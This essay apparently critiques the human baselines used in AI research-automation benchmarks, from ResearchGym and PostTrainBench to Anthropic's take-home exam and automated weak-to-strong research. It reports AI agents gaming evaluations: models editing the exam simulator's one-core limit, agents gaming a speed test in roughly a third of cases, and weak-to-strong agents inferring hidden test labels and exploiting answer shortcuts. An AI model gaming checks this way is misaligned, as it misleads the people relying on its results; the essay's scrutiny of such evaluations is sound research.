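Speedruns reward many small changes to one program. *ResearchGym* (Garikaparthi, Patwardhan and Cohan, 2026) sets a more open-ended problem, using five papers that leading conferences singled out in 2025. The agent receives a paper's data, grading scripts and the older methods it was meant to improve on, but not the paper's own method, and has to find its own way to improve on the older ones.

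The main agent was GPT-5 in a general-purpose scaffold. It had 12 hours, one A100 chip and $10 of model fees per run, with three runs per task. Higher is better on every metric below:

| Task | Average of three runs | Best run | Best older method supplied | Paper's method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learning new categories without forgetting old ones | 30.75 | 80.4 | 86.75 | 88.0 |
| Reading materials-science text | 13.95 | 41.85 | 84.4 | 85.35 |
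| Finding the text that matches an image | 37.4 | 58.95 | 60.65 | 63.35 |
| Explaining time-series predictions, metric A | 0.329 | 0.589 | 0.448 | 0.463 |
| Explaining time-series predictions, metric Z | 0.337 | 0.525 | 0.573 | 0.602 |
| Reusing experience in reinforcement learning | 580 | 1,407 | 3,395 | 4,102 |

The best runs scored far above the averages, with 80.4 against 30.75 on the first task and 1,407 against 580 on the last. If each average covers the same three runs as the best score, the other two runs averaged about 6 on the first task and 166 on the last. On other tasks, part of the difference comes from runs that produced no valid result and counted as zero. On the materials-science task, for example, one run scored 41.85 and the other two scored zero.

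The agent's scores of 80.4 and 1,407 are unimpressive because both are below what it would have achieved by running the best older method it was given. The paper's normalised scores don't show this because they divide the agent's result by the published one, which makes 80.4 look like 91% of the way to the published 88.0. On a scale where the best older method scores 0 and the published method scores 1, the agent's best run scores −5.0 on the first task and −2.8 on the last.

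The exception was one run on the time-series task. It used its own method and beat the paper by 27% on metric A, but fell 13% short on metric Z. The claim that the agent surpassed the paper is based on the average of the two ratios, which is 7% above the paper's score. This was also the only one of the 15 runs that improved on the supplied methods overall.

Garikaparthi and colleagues gave the best run on each task another 12 hours and $10, but most made no further progress. In a separate test, the agent scored only 78.5 on the first task even after they told it the core idea of the withheld method, which suggests that implementing an idea was a bigger obstacle than coming up with one. Claude Code with Opus 4.5 and Codex with GPT-5.2 showed similar weaknesses, although each had 24 hours and $20. The evaluators threw out one of Claude Code's results because it had combined scores from two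 incompatible versions of its method.

Garikaparthi and colleagues conclude that agents can occasionally match the best published work, but not reliably. The claim stands in a narrower form. With 12 hours and $10, GPT-5 beat the published method in one of its 15 runs, on one of that task's two metrics. How long the papers' authors worked is unknown, but it was surely much longer than 12 hours. The finding of unreliability applies to models from 2025, and the strongest models of late 2026 may do much better.

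### PostTrainBench and official chatbots

Post-training turns a base model, which has only learned to continue text, into a useful assistant. *PostTrainBench* tests whether agents can do this on their own. According to Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, the agent gets a base model with one to four billion parameters, one H100 chip and ten hours, with no starter code or human help. The score is an average over four base models and seven benchmarks in areas such as maths, coding and health advice.

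The human baseline is the 51.1% average score of the instruction-tuned models that companies released from the same base models. The best agent averaged 27.9% in the paper's 2026 ICML version, up from 23.2% in *Teaching AI to Improve AI*, an earlier summary of the project from ELLIS Institute Tübingen.

The two sides had very different resources. A company can put a team on post-training for months, with many chips and its own data. Nobody has tested what a skilled engineer could do with one chip and ten hours, and that engineer might also score well below 51.1%.

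The agents also had a narrower aim than the companies, which gave them an advantage. An agent trains a model for one benchmark at a time, such as a maths contest, so it can let the model get worse at everything else it might need to do. A company's model has to handle all seven benchmarks and whatever its users ask. In some cases the agents outscored the official models. This shows that specialising for a known test can produce a higher score on it, but not that the agents were better at post-training in general.

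The claim that agents lag behind official models *holds in a narrower form*. The best agent averaged 27.9% with ten hours on one chip for each combination of model and benchmark, while general-purpose models from companies with much larger budgets averaged 51.1%. This baseline *does not support* the stronger claim that agents are worse than people at post-training.

### Weco's self-improving agent

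In September 2026, the company Weco AI compared an agent that AI had improved with one that its own engineers had built. Weco makes AIDE, the scaffold that raised o1-preview's scores on RE-Bench and in old Kaggle contests. In *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents*, Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues (2026) started from a stripped-down version of AIDE and had another agent repeatedly rewrite its code. They tested each new version on a set of tasks and kept it if its score on hidden data beat the previous best. Over eight days the system proposed 99 rewrites, and seven were improvements.

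They then tested the result on four benchmarks not used in the selection. The human-engineered agent, developed over two years, is the one Weco uses in production. The last column divides the AI-improved agent's lead by its standard error, so a value below about 2 could easily be due to chance.

| Benchmark | Starting agent | AI-improved agent | Human-engineered agent | Lead over the human-engineered agent, in standard errors |
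|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALE-Bench (optimisation puzzles) | 1,536 | 1,790 | 1,511 | 7.7 |
| MLE-bench Lite (old Kaggle contests) | 0.678 | 0.722 | 0.708 | 1.1 |
| WeatherBench 2 (weather forecasting) | 0.262 | 0.793 | 0.404 | 2.0 |
| FML-Bench (ML research code) | 15.0% | 19.9% | 19.6% | 0.2 |

Only the lead on ALE-Bench is beyond reasonable doubt, and its baseline looks weak. The human-engineered agent scored slightly lower than the stripped-down one, so two years of engineering had apparently not helped with this type of problem. The AI-improved agent, by contrast, had been selected using similar puzzles. The WeatherBench 2 result is a large gain, but it comes from three runs on one task.

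Cheaper prompts may explain part of the advantage. The starting agent put its whole history into many of its prompts, while the improved one used summaries up to about 50 times smaller. Three of the benchmarks limit spending, so shorter prompts can leave money for more attempts. FML-Bench limits the number of steps instead, and the lead almost disappears there. Spending less per prompt is an improvement, but a narrower one than having better research ideas.

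Weco built both agents, ran the comparison and supplied the evidence that its baseline, the human-engineered agent, was strong. That evidence is a chart in which the baseline outscores six other agents on FML-Bench, though by margins that are small compared with the noise. The chart leaves out the agent that FML-Bench's creators introduced. Srikanth and colleagues explain that they wanted only agents developed independently of the benchmark. That is reasonable, but it means the chart can't show whether the baseline was the best agent available.

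The improved agent also had a lower reported rate of reward hacking than the human-engineered one. Across 38 combinations of low-level code and a training program that uses it, the improved agent gamed the speed test in 12 cases (32%) and the human-engineered agent in 15 (39%). This difference is too small to rank them.

The human-engineered agent, running on Claude Opus 4.7, also proposed the rewrites. To test whether an improved agent could take over that job, Weco had an intermediate version propose the rewrites in three runs and compared them with three runs led by the human-engineered agent. The final grades averaged 0.780 and 0.782, and Weco calls the test inconclusive.

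Weco claims that the AI-improved agent matches or exceeds the human-engineered one on all four benchmarks. The claim *stands in a narrower form*. With the same underlying models and limits, the AI-improved agent was clearly ahead on optimisation puzzles, probably ahead on one forecasting task, and about level on the two ML benchmarks. It also came from the most productive of three full runs; the other two accepted only two and four rewrites. The broader claim that AI now improves research agents better than human engineers do is *not supported by its baseline*. That baseline is a single product from one company, and there is no record of how many people worked on it or which tasks they were trying to improve.

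## Job applicants and estimated expert hours as the baseline

AI companies have some human scores that outsiders can't collect, such as job applicants' scores on a hiring exam. Anthropic's November 2025 claim that Claude Opus 4.5 beat every applicant within two hours holds up, but the model needed several tries to get the winning score. In an ordinary session it only tied with the best applicant, and people without a time limit were still clearly ahead in January 2026. By October, newer agents' solutions needed 30% fewer cycles than Opus 4.5's best solution. Outsiders can't tell whether that beats the best human solution, because Anthropic keeps the human score secret. Companies also compare models with estimates of how long an expert would need, which are much weaker baselines.

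### The exam

Applicants get a working but slow program and have to make it finish in as few clock cycles (a chip's basic time steps) as possible. The chip is simulated, so there is none of the timing noise that complicated the CIFAR-10 record.

The program sends 256 numbers down a branching tree. In each of 16 rounds it looks up the value stored at a number's current position, mixes the two together, and goes left or right depending on the result. sambhavg (2026), in *I tried Anthropic's Performance Takehome*, explains where people get stuck. The chip can do about 60 arithmetic operations per cycle but only two memory look-ups. With one look-up per number per round, the program needs at least

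256 × 16 ÷ 2 = 2,048 cycles

The program can get below that by loading the values near the top of the tree only once. There are only a few possible positions there, so it can choose among the loaded values by calculation. sambhavg did this in 8 of the 16 rounds, which halved the number of look-ups.

Hume watched Opus 4.5 reach the same kind of barrier. It met the hiring threshold in under an hour, then stopped because it concluded, as most people do, that memory access made further progress impossible. After Hume told it what cycle count was achievable, it found a way to improve its solution.

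These are the scores Anthropic had released by January 2026. Lower is better.

| Who or what | Conditions | Cycles |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | Many hours in Anthropic's harness | 2,164 |
| Best applicant | Two hours, with heavy use of Claude 4 | About 1,790 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Ordinary Claude Code session | 1,790 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Two hours in the harness | 1,579 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Many more than two hours in the harness | 1,548 |
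| Claude Opus 4.5 | 11.5 hours in the harness | 1,487 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Many hours in an improved harness | 1,363 |
| Best person | No time limit | Secret, but "substantially better" than 1,363 |

The harness is a scaffold that spends extra computation on the problem by making several tries in parallel.

### The applicants and their two hours

The claim that Opus 4.5 scored higher than any applicant depends on its result in the harness, where it reached 1,579 cycles, 12% fewer than the best applicant. In an ordinary session it only tied the best applicant, apparently after a hint from Hume. Hume doesn't say whether the model got a similar hint in the harness, or how many tries ran at once. The model and the applicants had the same elapsed time, but not necessarily the same labour hours.

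Selecting the best try is partly fair, because applicants can also see the cycle count while working and submit their best version. The human score is also the best from a large group, so a typical applicant would have done far worse. According to Hume, by May 2025 more than half of applicants would have got a better result by giving the whole exam to Claude Code, which then ran the much weaker Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

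Hume gives a total of over 1,000 applicants, but most of them probably took an earlier version of the exam with a four-hour limit. Anthropic began using the exam around the start of 2024 and shortened it to two hours only after Opus 4 beat almost all applicants in May 2025. By November, the two-hour version was too easy for Opus 4.5. Anthropic has not published how many applicants took each version, but if they arrived at a steady rate, about three quarters took the four-hour exam and about 250 took the two-hour one. The two versions also had different instructions and starting code, so their cycle counts aren't directly comparable.

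This makes the baseline only a little weaker. If scores follow a normal distribution, the best of 250 people is expected to score 2.8 standard deviations above average, and the best of 1,000 is expected to score 3.2 above. The larger limitation is that the people tested were all applicants. Dozens of them were good enough for Anthropic to hire, but they had never seen this simulated chip before, and they spent about half of their two hours reading. Staff may also be stronger than applicants. On the puzzle exam that replaced this one, one of Hume's colleagues scored higher than any applicant had so far.

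The best applicant reached about 1,790 cycles in two hours with help from a Claude 4 model, so this isn't the score of an unaided person. But Opus 4 working alone for many hours got down only to 2,164 cycles, which suggests the applicant contributed a great deal. Weak motivation is unlikely to have held the applicants back, since they wanted the job.

The claim *stands in a narrower form*. Opus 4.5 reached 1,579 cycles in two hours with an unknown number of parallel tries, while the best of probably a few hundred applicants reached about 1,790 in the same time with help from an older Claude model. The announcement presents this as an AI model outperforming strong candidates on important technical skills, which is fair for this kind of short, self-contained task. The result does not show that Opus 4.5 was better than Anthropic's performance engineers. Hume says their work is now mostly difficult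 debugging, systems design and checking that systems are correct, which are hard to test objectively without a lot of time.

The announcement's footnote also says that Opus 4.5 "matched the best-ever human candidate" when it worked in Claude Code with no time limit. Two months later, Hume wrote that the fastest human solution was substantially better than anything Claude had achieved, even with extensive computation. Both statements can be true only if the footnote compares a model with no time limit to a person who had two hours. If the footnote is read as claiming parity with people who also had unlimited time, the claim is *not supported by its baseline*.

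People could still outperform Opus 4.5 on Hume's replacement exam, which consists of puzzles with a tiny, unusual set of instructions. But Hume was looking for a problem on which people could do better, and had rejected an earlier candidate, based on a difficult optimisation from Hume's own work, because Opus 4.5 solved it. The exam is therefore evidence that people still had an advantage on some problems, but it doesn't measure how common those problems are.

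### Scores since Anthropic released the exam

Anthropic published the original exam in January 2026 as an open challenge without a time limit. In the accompanying instructions, Anthropic (2026) warns that none of the first-day entries below 1,300 cycles was valid, because in each case a language model had changed the tests to make the problem easier. Typically, a model writes code for several processor cores, gets no speed-up, and then "fixes" the simulator's deliberate limit of one core.

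Later results come from better-controlled settings. The only person in the table below, sambhavg, reported 1,218 cycles in February. In *CORAL*, Qu, Zheng and colleagues (2026) let one or more agents work on the problem for a long time with shared notes. In *AgentDiscover*, Farahbakhsh, Sela and colleagues (2026) gave an agent a searchable database of its earlier attempts and restarted it with a fresh memory when it stalled. A community leaderboard, described in Paradigm's *About the Anthropic Take-Home Challenge*, includes a few reference runs in Claude Code. In *Solving Anthropic's Original Performance Take-Home with OpenEvolve*, dmytro used an open-source scaffold that picks earlier programs by a fixed rule and prompts the model to improve them.

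| Who or what | Time, cost or submissions | Cycles |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro in OpenEvolve | About 30 minutes and $3 | 2,160 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 in Claude Code | 3 hours | 1,378 |
| Claude Opus 4.6, one CORAL agent | 56 submissions | 1,350 |
| sambhavg | No time limit | 1,218 |
| Claude Opus 4.6, four CORAL agents | 596 submissions | 1,103 |
| Claude Opus 5 in AgentDiscover | $25 | 1,016 |
| Claude Fable 5 in Claude Code | 4 hours | 999 |
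| Claude Opus 5 in AgentDiscover | $100 | 960 |

sambhavg's score independently confirms part of Hume's account, since it beat Opus 4.5's best result of 1,363. But sambhavg reports neither how many hours the work took nor whether an AI helped, so it can't be restated as a comparison at equal effort.

The best agents of late 2026 would almost certainly beat applicants under exam conditions. Given four hours, Fable 5 wrote a program that needs 44% fewer cycles than the best program an applicant wrote in two. Opus 5 reached 1,016 cycles for $25, which would pay for ten minutes of an engineer's time at $150 an hour. These are single runs, and Paradigm cautions that its reference scores may not be reproducible, but the margins are large. Cheating is also a less likely explanation than it was in January, because Paradigm runs each submission on nine random inputs and keeps the highest cycle count,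 and AgentDiscover scores programs on a server that the agent can't alter.

It is still unknown whether agents have beaten the best person. Anthropic has said only that the best human score was substantially below 1,363 cycles, which could mean 1,200 or 950. About two weeks after the release, corsix wrote in *Anthropics Compiler Challenge* that a solution under 1,000 cycles was possible, so someone had probably found one by then, with or without AI. The claim that agents now beat every human solution is *not supported by its baseline*, though Anthropic could settle it by publishing the best human score.

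Qu and colleagues say their four agents improved the best known score from 1,363 to 1,103. They define the state of the art as the best previous result by a human or an AI, but 1,363 was only the best score from a Claude model. Anthropic had already said that a person had done substantially better, and sambhavg had published 1,218 two months earlier. The agents did beat Claude's earlier record, so the claim *stands in a narrower form*.

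The scaffold affects these results as much as the model does. With Opus 4.6, Qu and colleagues got 2,740 cycles from OpenEvolve after 363 submissions, and 1,350 from a single CORAL agent after 56. In dmytro's test, Claude Sonnet 4.5 failed to improve the starting code in 20 attempts, though it had reached 1,548 cycles in Anthropic's harness. A poor score from one scaffold is therefore weak evidence that a model can't do the task. The choice of scaffold matters less with Opus 5. All five scaffolds that Farahbakhsh and colleagues tested had matched or beaten sambhavg by the time $50 had been spent on each.

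Newer models may also have learned the answers in training, because sambhavg and corsix both explained the main tricks online in early 2026. Qu and colleagues gave their agents no internet access, and Farahbakhsh and colleagues turned off web search for this task, but neither step removes what a model has already learned. This matters less for the two-hour claim about Opus 4.5, which predates the release.

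corsix considers the exam an acceptable test of compiler engineering, the craft of turning programs into efficient machine instructions. It leaves out several standard difficulties, though, including instructions that take more than one cycle and the effects of a memory cache. corsix also prefers it without a time limit, which is the condition under which the human baseline is strongest and least documented.

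### Turning speed-ups into expert hours

Anthropic also tests its models on its own ML tasks before release. The system card for Opus 4.5 lists tasks that include writing a kernel (low-level code for an AI chip), forecasting time series and speeding up the training of a language model. For the kernel and training tasks, Anthropic equates a given speed-up with a given number of hours of expert work.

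An estimate of this kind needs no baseliners, which makes it cheap but hard to check. It also applies only to the speed-up that somebody estimated. Suppose an evaluator judges that an expert would need 10 hours to make a program 5 times as fast, and an agent makes it 25 times as fast. The agent has clearly passed the 10-hour mark, but its result could be worth very different amounts of work:

| Assumption about the expert | Hours to reach a 25-fold speed-up |
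|---|---|
| Each further fivefold gain takes the same time | 20 |
| Hours rise in proportion to the speed-up | 50 |
| The second fivefold gain takes ten times as long as the first | 110 |

The third assumption is often the most realistic, because people make the easy improvements first. For example, the released version of Anthropic's hiring exam starts at 147,734 cycles, and sambhavg's first working attempt ran in 2,107, a 70-fold speed-up. All the later refinements, down to 1,218 cycles, added a factor of only 1.7.

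The size of a speed-up also depends on how slow the starting code is. Applicants in the two-hour exam started from a faster program that took 18,532 cycles. Compared with that program, the same 2,107-cycle solution is a speed-up of less than 9x.

The main problem with interpreting the newest training result is that the speedup depends on the starting code. Data Science Dojo, summarising Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, reports that Mythos 5 made the training of a small model 69.61 times as fast. Contributors to the NanoGPT speedrun together cut its training time by a factor of about 31 over nearly two years. Anthropic's starting code probably left much more room for improvement, since Mythos 5 is unlikely to have done twice as well as all of those contributors combined.

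The 69.61-fold speed-up *stands as stated*, as a measurement of one model on one task. Estimating its worth in expert hours by dividing 69.61 by the speed-up at some threshold and multiplying by that threshold's hours would be meaningless. A claim about how many expert hours the result is worth is *not supported by its baseline* unless experts have timed or at least estimated a speed-up of that size. Recording the progress of a few engineers every few hours as they worked on the same code for a week would be far more informative than a threshold.

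Anthropic doesn't treat such results as proof that a model can replace its staff. In the system card for the later Mythos 5.1, it writes that the model "remains well below the capability of our human researchers and engineers". That statement is about the whole job, so a large speed-up on one task doesn't contradict it. Anthropic is also judging its own employees and its own product, so the statement deserves less weight than a measured comparison.

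### OpenAI's self-improvement tests

OpenAI tests whether its models could speed up AI development, and in July 2026 it replaced most of the tests it used for this. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) describes five, of which three have some kind of human reference:

| Test | What the agent has to do | Human reference |
|---|---|---|
| Internal Research Debugging | Find and fix 41 real bugs from OpenAI's experiments | Researchers needed hours to days |
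| KernelGen 1P | Write fast code for OpenAI's own hardware | None |
| NanoGPT | Cut the training time of a small language model | Best human solution scores 72.38% |
| PostTrainBench Lite | Turn a base model into one that does well on a given benchmark | Official instruction-tuned models |
| MLE-Bench Revised | Solve 72 ML contest problems | None; solutions come from AI |

The debugging test has the most relevant people, since experienced researchers fixed these bugs in their own work. But it includes only bugs that somebody had solved, so the human success rate is automatically 100%, and leaving out the bugs that researchers gave up on favours the humans. The agents may also have an advantage, because a model that knows it is looking for a bug may skip having to notice that something is wrong. The estimate of "hours to days" is also too vague to show how a model compares with a person on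 any particular bug.

OpenAI concludes that GPT-5.6 Sol, its strongest model at the time, solved only some of the difficult bugs. This conclusion *stands in a narrower form*, because it compares a model's attempts with people's eventual successes. An older test in the same series had a more serious fault. OpenAI reviewed it and found that some problems were impossible to solve under the test conditions, so low scores had made earlier models look worse than they were.

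In the NanoGPT test, the agent has one H100 chip, and its score is the share of the original training time that it removes:

score = (original time − new time) ÷ original time

A score of 72.38% therefore means that the best human solution trains the model 3.6 times as fast as the starting code. The same increase in score represents a larger speedup near the top of the scale. Going from 60% to 80% doubles the training speed, from 2.5 to 5 times the original.

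OpenAI doesn't say who wrote the human solution or how long it took. That solution can't be the full progress of the public speedrun, whose 31-fold speed-up would score 97% on this scale. OpenAI reports that Sol improved substantially on GPT-5.5 but doesn't claim that it beat the human solution.

PostTrainBench Lite gives agents five hours to train chatbots, instead of the ten they had on the full benchmark. A score of 0 means no better than the base model, and 1 means at least as good as the official instruction-tuned model. Scores are capped at 1, so they don't show how far an agent gets ahead. If an agent's uncapped scores on four tasks were 1.6, 1.6, 0.4 and 0.4, its average would be 1, matching the official models, but OpenAI would record 0.7. The cap is useful, though, because it limits the credit an agent can earn by specialising in a single benchmark.

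MLE-Bench Revised drops the human baseline that made the original benchmark notable. OpenAI uses a scaffold with extra computation to generate a set of strong solutions, then ranks each new solution against them. An agent at the 60th percentile has beaten 60% of those AI solutions, but its position among Kaggle competitors is unknown. Agents can also see their test score for up to three submissions. The test is therefore useful for comparing models with each other but can't support claims about how they compare with people.

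OpenAI combines tests of this kind into a single self-improvement index. Sol scored 16.2 points higher on it than GPT-5.5, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol autonomously post-trained the smaller Luna model*. This gain can't be converted into a comparison with humans, because the index averages scores measured against different baselines, including researchers' solutions, openly released instruction-tuned models and other AI output. OpenAI judged that none of the GPT-5.6 models had reached the level of self-improvement ability that its safety rules class as High. These results are from July, and OpenAI's GPT-6 models may do considerably better.

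Outside the tests, OpenAI said that Sol had autonomously post-trained Luna, a smaller model in the same family, after a researcher gave it a loosely specified prompt. Kathy Shi, an OpenAI researcher, said a team of senior researchers might previously have worked on this. Another employee, Jason Liu, then explained that most of the configuration already existed from Sol's own post-training. Sol had to adapt it to the smaller model and run the job. Liu thought this work would otherwise have taken two staff researchers "maybe an extra two weeks".

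That is another estimate of expert hours, about 160 if both people worked full time. The claim about Luna *stands in a narrower form*, as a claim about adapting and running an existing training recipe. The claimed saving of four researcher-weeks is *not supported by its baseline*, which is one employee's guess about work that nobody did. OpenAI could get a better figure by looking up how long its researchers took the last time they adapted a recipe to a smaller model.

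## A study's own authors as the baseline for weak-to-strong supervision

In April 2026, Anthropic reported that AI agents had outperformed human researchers on an open problem in AI safety, which is how to train a strong model when the only labels come from a weaker one. On a scale where 1 is as good as training on correct labels, nine Claude Opus 4.6 agents reached 0.97 after 800 agent-hours and cost about $18,000. Two of the study's authors had reached 0.23 in seven days. Luck can't plausibly explain a lead that large, but the authors were only tuning existing methods, while the agents could invent new ones. The agents' best method also worked on maths and, less well, on code. Another of their methods made no clear difference to one of Anthropic's production models.

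### Performance gap recovered

Companies train chatbots partly on people's judgements of which answers are better, which works only if people can tell. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, asked what happens when a model's output is too complex for people to judge, such as a million lines of complicated code. Nobody can test this directly yet, so they used a small model in place of the human supervisor. Their experiment has three steps, which *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) describes as the usual procedure in later work too:

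1. Train a small model, the teacher, on correct labels. Then have it label new examples, some of which it will get wrong.
2. Train a larger model, the student, on the teacher's labels.
3. Train another copy of the larger model on correct labels, to see how well it can do with full supervision.

The measure of success is the performance gap recovered (PGR):

PGR = (student's result − teacher's result) ÷ (fully supervised student's result − teacher's result)

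Performance gap recovered (PGR) scores a student model on a scale where its teacher is 0 and the fully supervised student is 1. Suppose the teacher is right 60% of the time and the fully supervised student 80%. A student that learns from the teacher's labels and reaches 70% has a PGR of (70 − 60) ÷ (80 − 60), or 0.5. On the same scale, a PGR of 0.23 means 64.6% accuracy and 0.97 means 79.4%. A student that does worse than its teacher has a negative PGR.

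A student model can outperform its teacher because it may have already learned much of what the task requires during earlier training. The teacher's labels then only have to indicate which of the student's abilities to use. On language tasks, Burns and colleagues typically recovered about half of the performance gap between a GPT-2-level teacher and GPT-4. They recovered nearly 80% with a training rule that rewards the student for being confident in its own predictions.

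Their results were much worse for predicting which chatbot answers people prefer. OpenAI's *weak to strong generalization*, a summary of the same work, reports that the confidence rule "still doesn't work on ChatGPT preference data". Anthropic used this kind of task for its human baseline, so a low human score there doesn't by itself suggest careless work.

### What the authors and the agents did

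In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues used two small open Qwen models, a teacher with 0.5 billion parameters and a student with 4 billion. Each training run takes less than two hours. The task is to pick the better of two chatbot answers. Some test questions came from the same collections as the training data, and others came from different ones.

Two of the five authors spent seven days tuning four methods from earlier papers:

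- training the student on all of the teacher's labels
- training it only on the labels the teacher was confident about
- drawing out the student's own judgement without a teacher
- training the student to write critiques that help the teacher label better

The best of these reached 0.23.

The nine agents then took over. Each had its own workspace, a forum and code store shared with the others, and access to a server that returned a PGR for any set of predictions. They also had the authors' code for the four methods. Wen and colleagues gave each agent a different, deliberately vague starting direction. Anthropic's announcement of the study, *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), gives the examples of using interpretability tools, which examine a model's internal workings, and of changing how much weight each training example gets.

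The directions helped. A team of nine agents without them soon converged on similar ideas and scored a little under 0.69, almost three times the human score. Anthropic describes only one team of each kind, so part of the difference between that score and the directed team's 0.97 could be chance.

Wen and colleagues describe five of the methods that the agents found:

| Method | How it works | PGR |
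|---|---|---|
| CCS + Evolution Strategy | Looks inside the student for a pattern that separates right from wrong answers, and gives more weight to labels that agree with it | 0.93 |
| EM Posterior | Estimates when the teacher tends to be wrong and corrects its labels | 0.78 |
| Overlap Density | Keeps the half of the examples whose labels best fit the student's own way of grouping them | 0.75 |
| MDL Curriculum | Trains on the half of the labels the teacher is surest of, then more gently on all of them | 0.68 |
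| Epiplexity | Trusts a label less if the student learns little from that example | 0.62 |

Even the lowest of these scores is well over twice the authors' 0.23, so the agents' lead doesn't depend on a single outlier. The authors had expected several of the agents' directions to fail.

MDL Curriculum is the most informative about the baseline because it differs little from a method the authors tuned. That method trains on confident labels, and MDL Curriculum adds a second stage that brings back the remaining examples. If so small a change really raises the score from at most 0.23 to 0.68, the authors missed an easy improvement that people free to change the methods might have found. Alternatively, the way the agents selected their results may have inflated the 0.68. Either way, 0.23 is a poor guide to what researchers could achieve on this problem.

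### The authors as baseliners

The authors knew the subject. Two of the five, Jan Hendrik Kirchner and Jan Leike, had worked on the 2023 paper that introduced PGR, but Wen and colleagues don't say whether these two did the tuning.

This baseline's weakness is that the authors and the agents had different tasks. Authors usually tune earlier methods to give a new method something to beat, and they stop when the comparison looks fair, whereas the agents had to push the score as high as they could. The authors also had a professional interest in the agents doing well. This matters even if they didn't deliberately hold back, because people who are building a new system rarely put as much effort into the methods it competes with. Weco's comparison had a similar problem, since the company built both of the agents it compared.

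There is also only one human result, from a single pair of people, so nobody can estimate how much another pair's score would have differed. Wen and colleagues don't report whether the authors used AI assistants or how much computing power they had.

### Hours and cost

The human effort is given only as "seven days", so any comparison of hours requires assumptions. If both authors worked eight hours a day on all seven days, they spent 112 hours, about a seventh of the agents' 800.

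Their labour would have cost about as much as the agents did. The table uses $150 an hour, the rate Chen, Wen and Kirchner paid the human researchers in a follow-up study, *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026). Anthropic's own staff may cost more.

| Assumption | Hours | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Both authors worked half-time, or the seven days were their combined total | 56 | $8,400 |
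| Both worked eight-hour days | 112 | $16,800 |
| Both worked twelve-hour days | 168 | $25,200 |
| Nine agents, as reported | 800 | About $18,000 |

The agents' $18,000 includes the computer time for their experiments, while the authors' figures cover only labour. Adding the authors' computer time would raise those figures.

Other omissions make the agents look cheaper than they were. Wen and colleagues refined the agents' set-up over many development runs and learned, for example, that a fixed workflow made the agents do worse. People also had to build the test sets, watch for cheating and check the resulting methods. The $18,000 apparently covers only one team's run and none of this work. Wen and colleagues do say that understanding and checking the agents' solutions took far less time than inventing them would have.

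The agents also worked after the two authors and had the benefit of their week of work. According to Anthropic, the agents started from the human baseline and reached 0.97 after five further days. The authors never got a second week. A comparison at equal cost, which nobody has run, would also give the authors another $18,000 and let them try anything they liked. At $150 an hour, that would pay for 120 hours, or seven and a half more days for two people, less whatever they spent on experiments.

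### Unlimited scoring

The agents could submit predictions to the scoring server as often as they wanted. Wen and colleagues acknowledge that this made their test set "essentially" a validation set, data developers use to choose between versions of their work. The 0.97 is therefore the score on the data the agents used to find the method.

The best-of-k arithmetic gives a rough estimate of this effect. Retraining the same method with a different random seed (the number that sets a program's random choices) changes its score slightly. If the standard deviation is 0.05, the best of 150 runs will score on average 0.13 above a typical run. For selection to produce the agents' whole lead of 0.74, the standard deviation would have to be about 0.28, or 0.23 with 1,000 runs. That much variation between seeds is very unlikely. But in one extreme case, an agent picked the model with the luckiest seed,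 used it to train the next generation of models, and repeated the process. Selection over several generations can raise the score by more than this calculation allows.

Human researchers also check their methods against the correct labels. Burns and colleagues did so many times during their 2023 project, but they held back their largest model and about half of their language tasks. There is no public record of how often the two authors in the 2026 study checked their scores, but they had one week to tune four methods, so they presumably made far fewer submissions than the agents.

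The agents also engaged in outright reward hacking. On the maths and coding data, they found patterns that gave away the answers without the teacher's help, or worked out the answers without using either model. They also used the scoring server's feedback to infer a few hidden test labels. The authors had not predicted these tricks, and when they blocked some, the agents found others. Limiting submissions helped only when the agents were allowed very few, around ten over hundreds of hours of work.

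Anthropic says it detected and disqualified the entries that hacked the maths and coding tasks. It used the chat data for the main comparison because that data was harder to game. But it doesn't say whether the 0.97 is still partly due to lucky seeds. The code and data are public, so anyone could check by rerunning the winning method with new seeds on chat comparisons that the agents never scored against.

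### Transfer to other data

Wen and colleagues took two of the agents' methods from the chat task and tried them on maths and code, where the model has to judge whether a solution is correct. They allowed themselves to adjust numerical settings but not to change the methods.

The best method scored 0.94 on maths and 0.47 on code, which was still about double the human baseline. This is the strongest evidence that the agents found a real improvement, because seeds that happened to suit the chat test wouldn't help on maths problems. It isn't conclusive, since the maths and coding data contained shortcuts that the agents had exploited elsewhere in the study. A method developed on chat data is less likely to depend on those shortcuts, but it could still benefit from them by accident.

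The other method scored 0.75 on maths but worsened results on code. It relies heavily on the student's untrained guesses about which answers are right, and those guesses are much less accurate on code. Researchers would therefore have to test either method on a new task before using it there.

### The trial on Claude Sonnet 4

Anthropic also tried one method on Claude Sonnet 4, with the systems it uses to train its commercial models. The best configuration improved the result on held-out data by 0.5 points, which was within the noise. These points aren't on the PGR scale, so they can't be compared directly with 0.97.

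The published accounts differ on which method was tested on a production model. Anthropic's announcement describes it as the agents' most effective method, but Wen and colleagues identify it in their technical report as EM Posterior, which had scored 0.78 on the chat data. The technical report is more specific and is probably right. If so, there is no published test of the 0.97 method on a production model.

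EM Posterior corrects the teacher's labels partly by asking the untrained student which of two answers it prefers. Wen and colleagues explain that on the production data, the preferences of Sonnet 4's base model were too weak to correct many labels. They suspect they asked in the wrong way, because they had the model choose A or B in a single token and didn't try letting it reason first. Their explanation is plausible and matches the failure on code, where the student's guesses were also poor, but it is untested.

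The Decoder's *Claude beat human researchers on an alignment task* reported the trial as showing that the winning method's gains vanished in production. That claim *stands in a narrower form*. One of the agents' methods, probably not the winning one, gave no measurable gain when tested on one production model with one way of asking for the model's preferences.

### Whether this research is practical to automate

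Wen and colleagues conclude that automated research is already practical on "outcome-gradable" problems, those where a computer can score the result. They think the main bottleneck in alignment research, the work of making AI systems behave as people intend, will move from having and testing ideas to designing good measures. Anthropic adds that agents might compensate for poor "research taste", the sense of which ideas are worth trying, by running many experiments. The agents' success in directions that the authors had written off gives this some support.

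Anthropic says that it deliberately chose a problem unusually well suited to automation, and that the experiment does not show that AI models are general-purpose alignment scientists.

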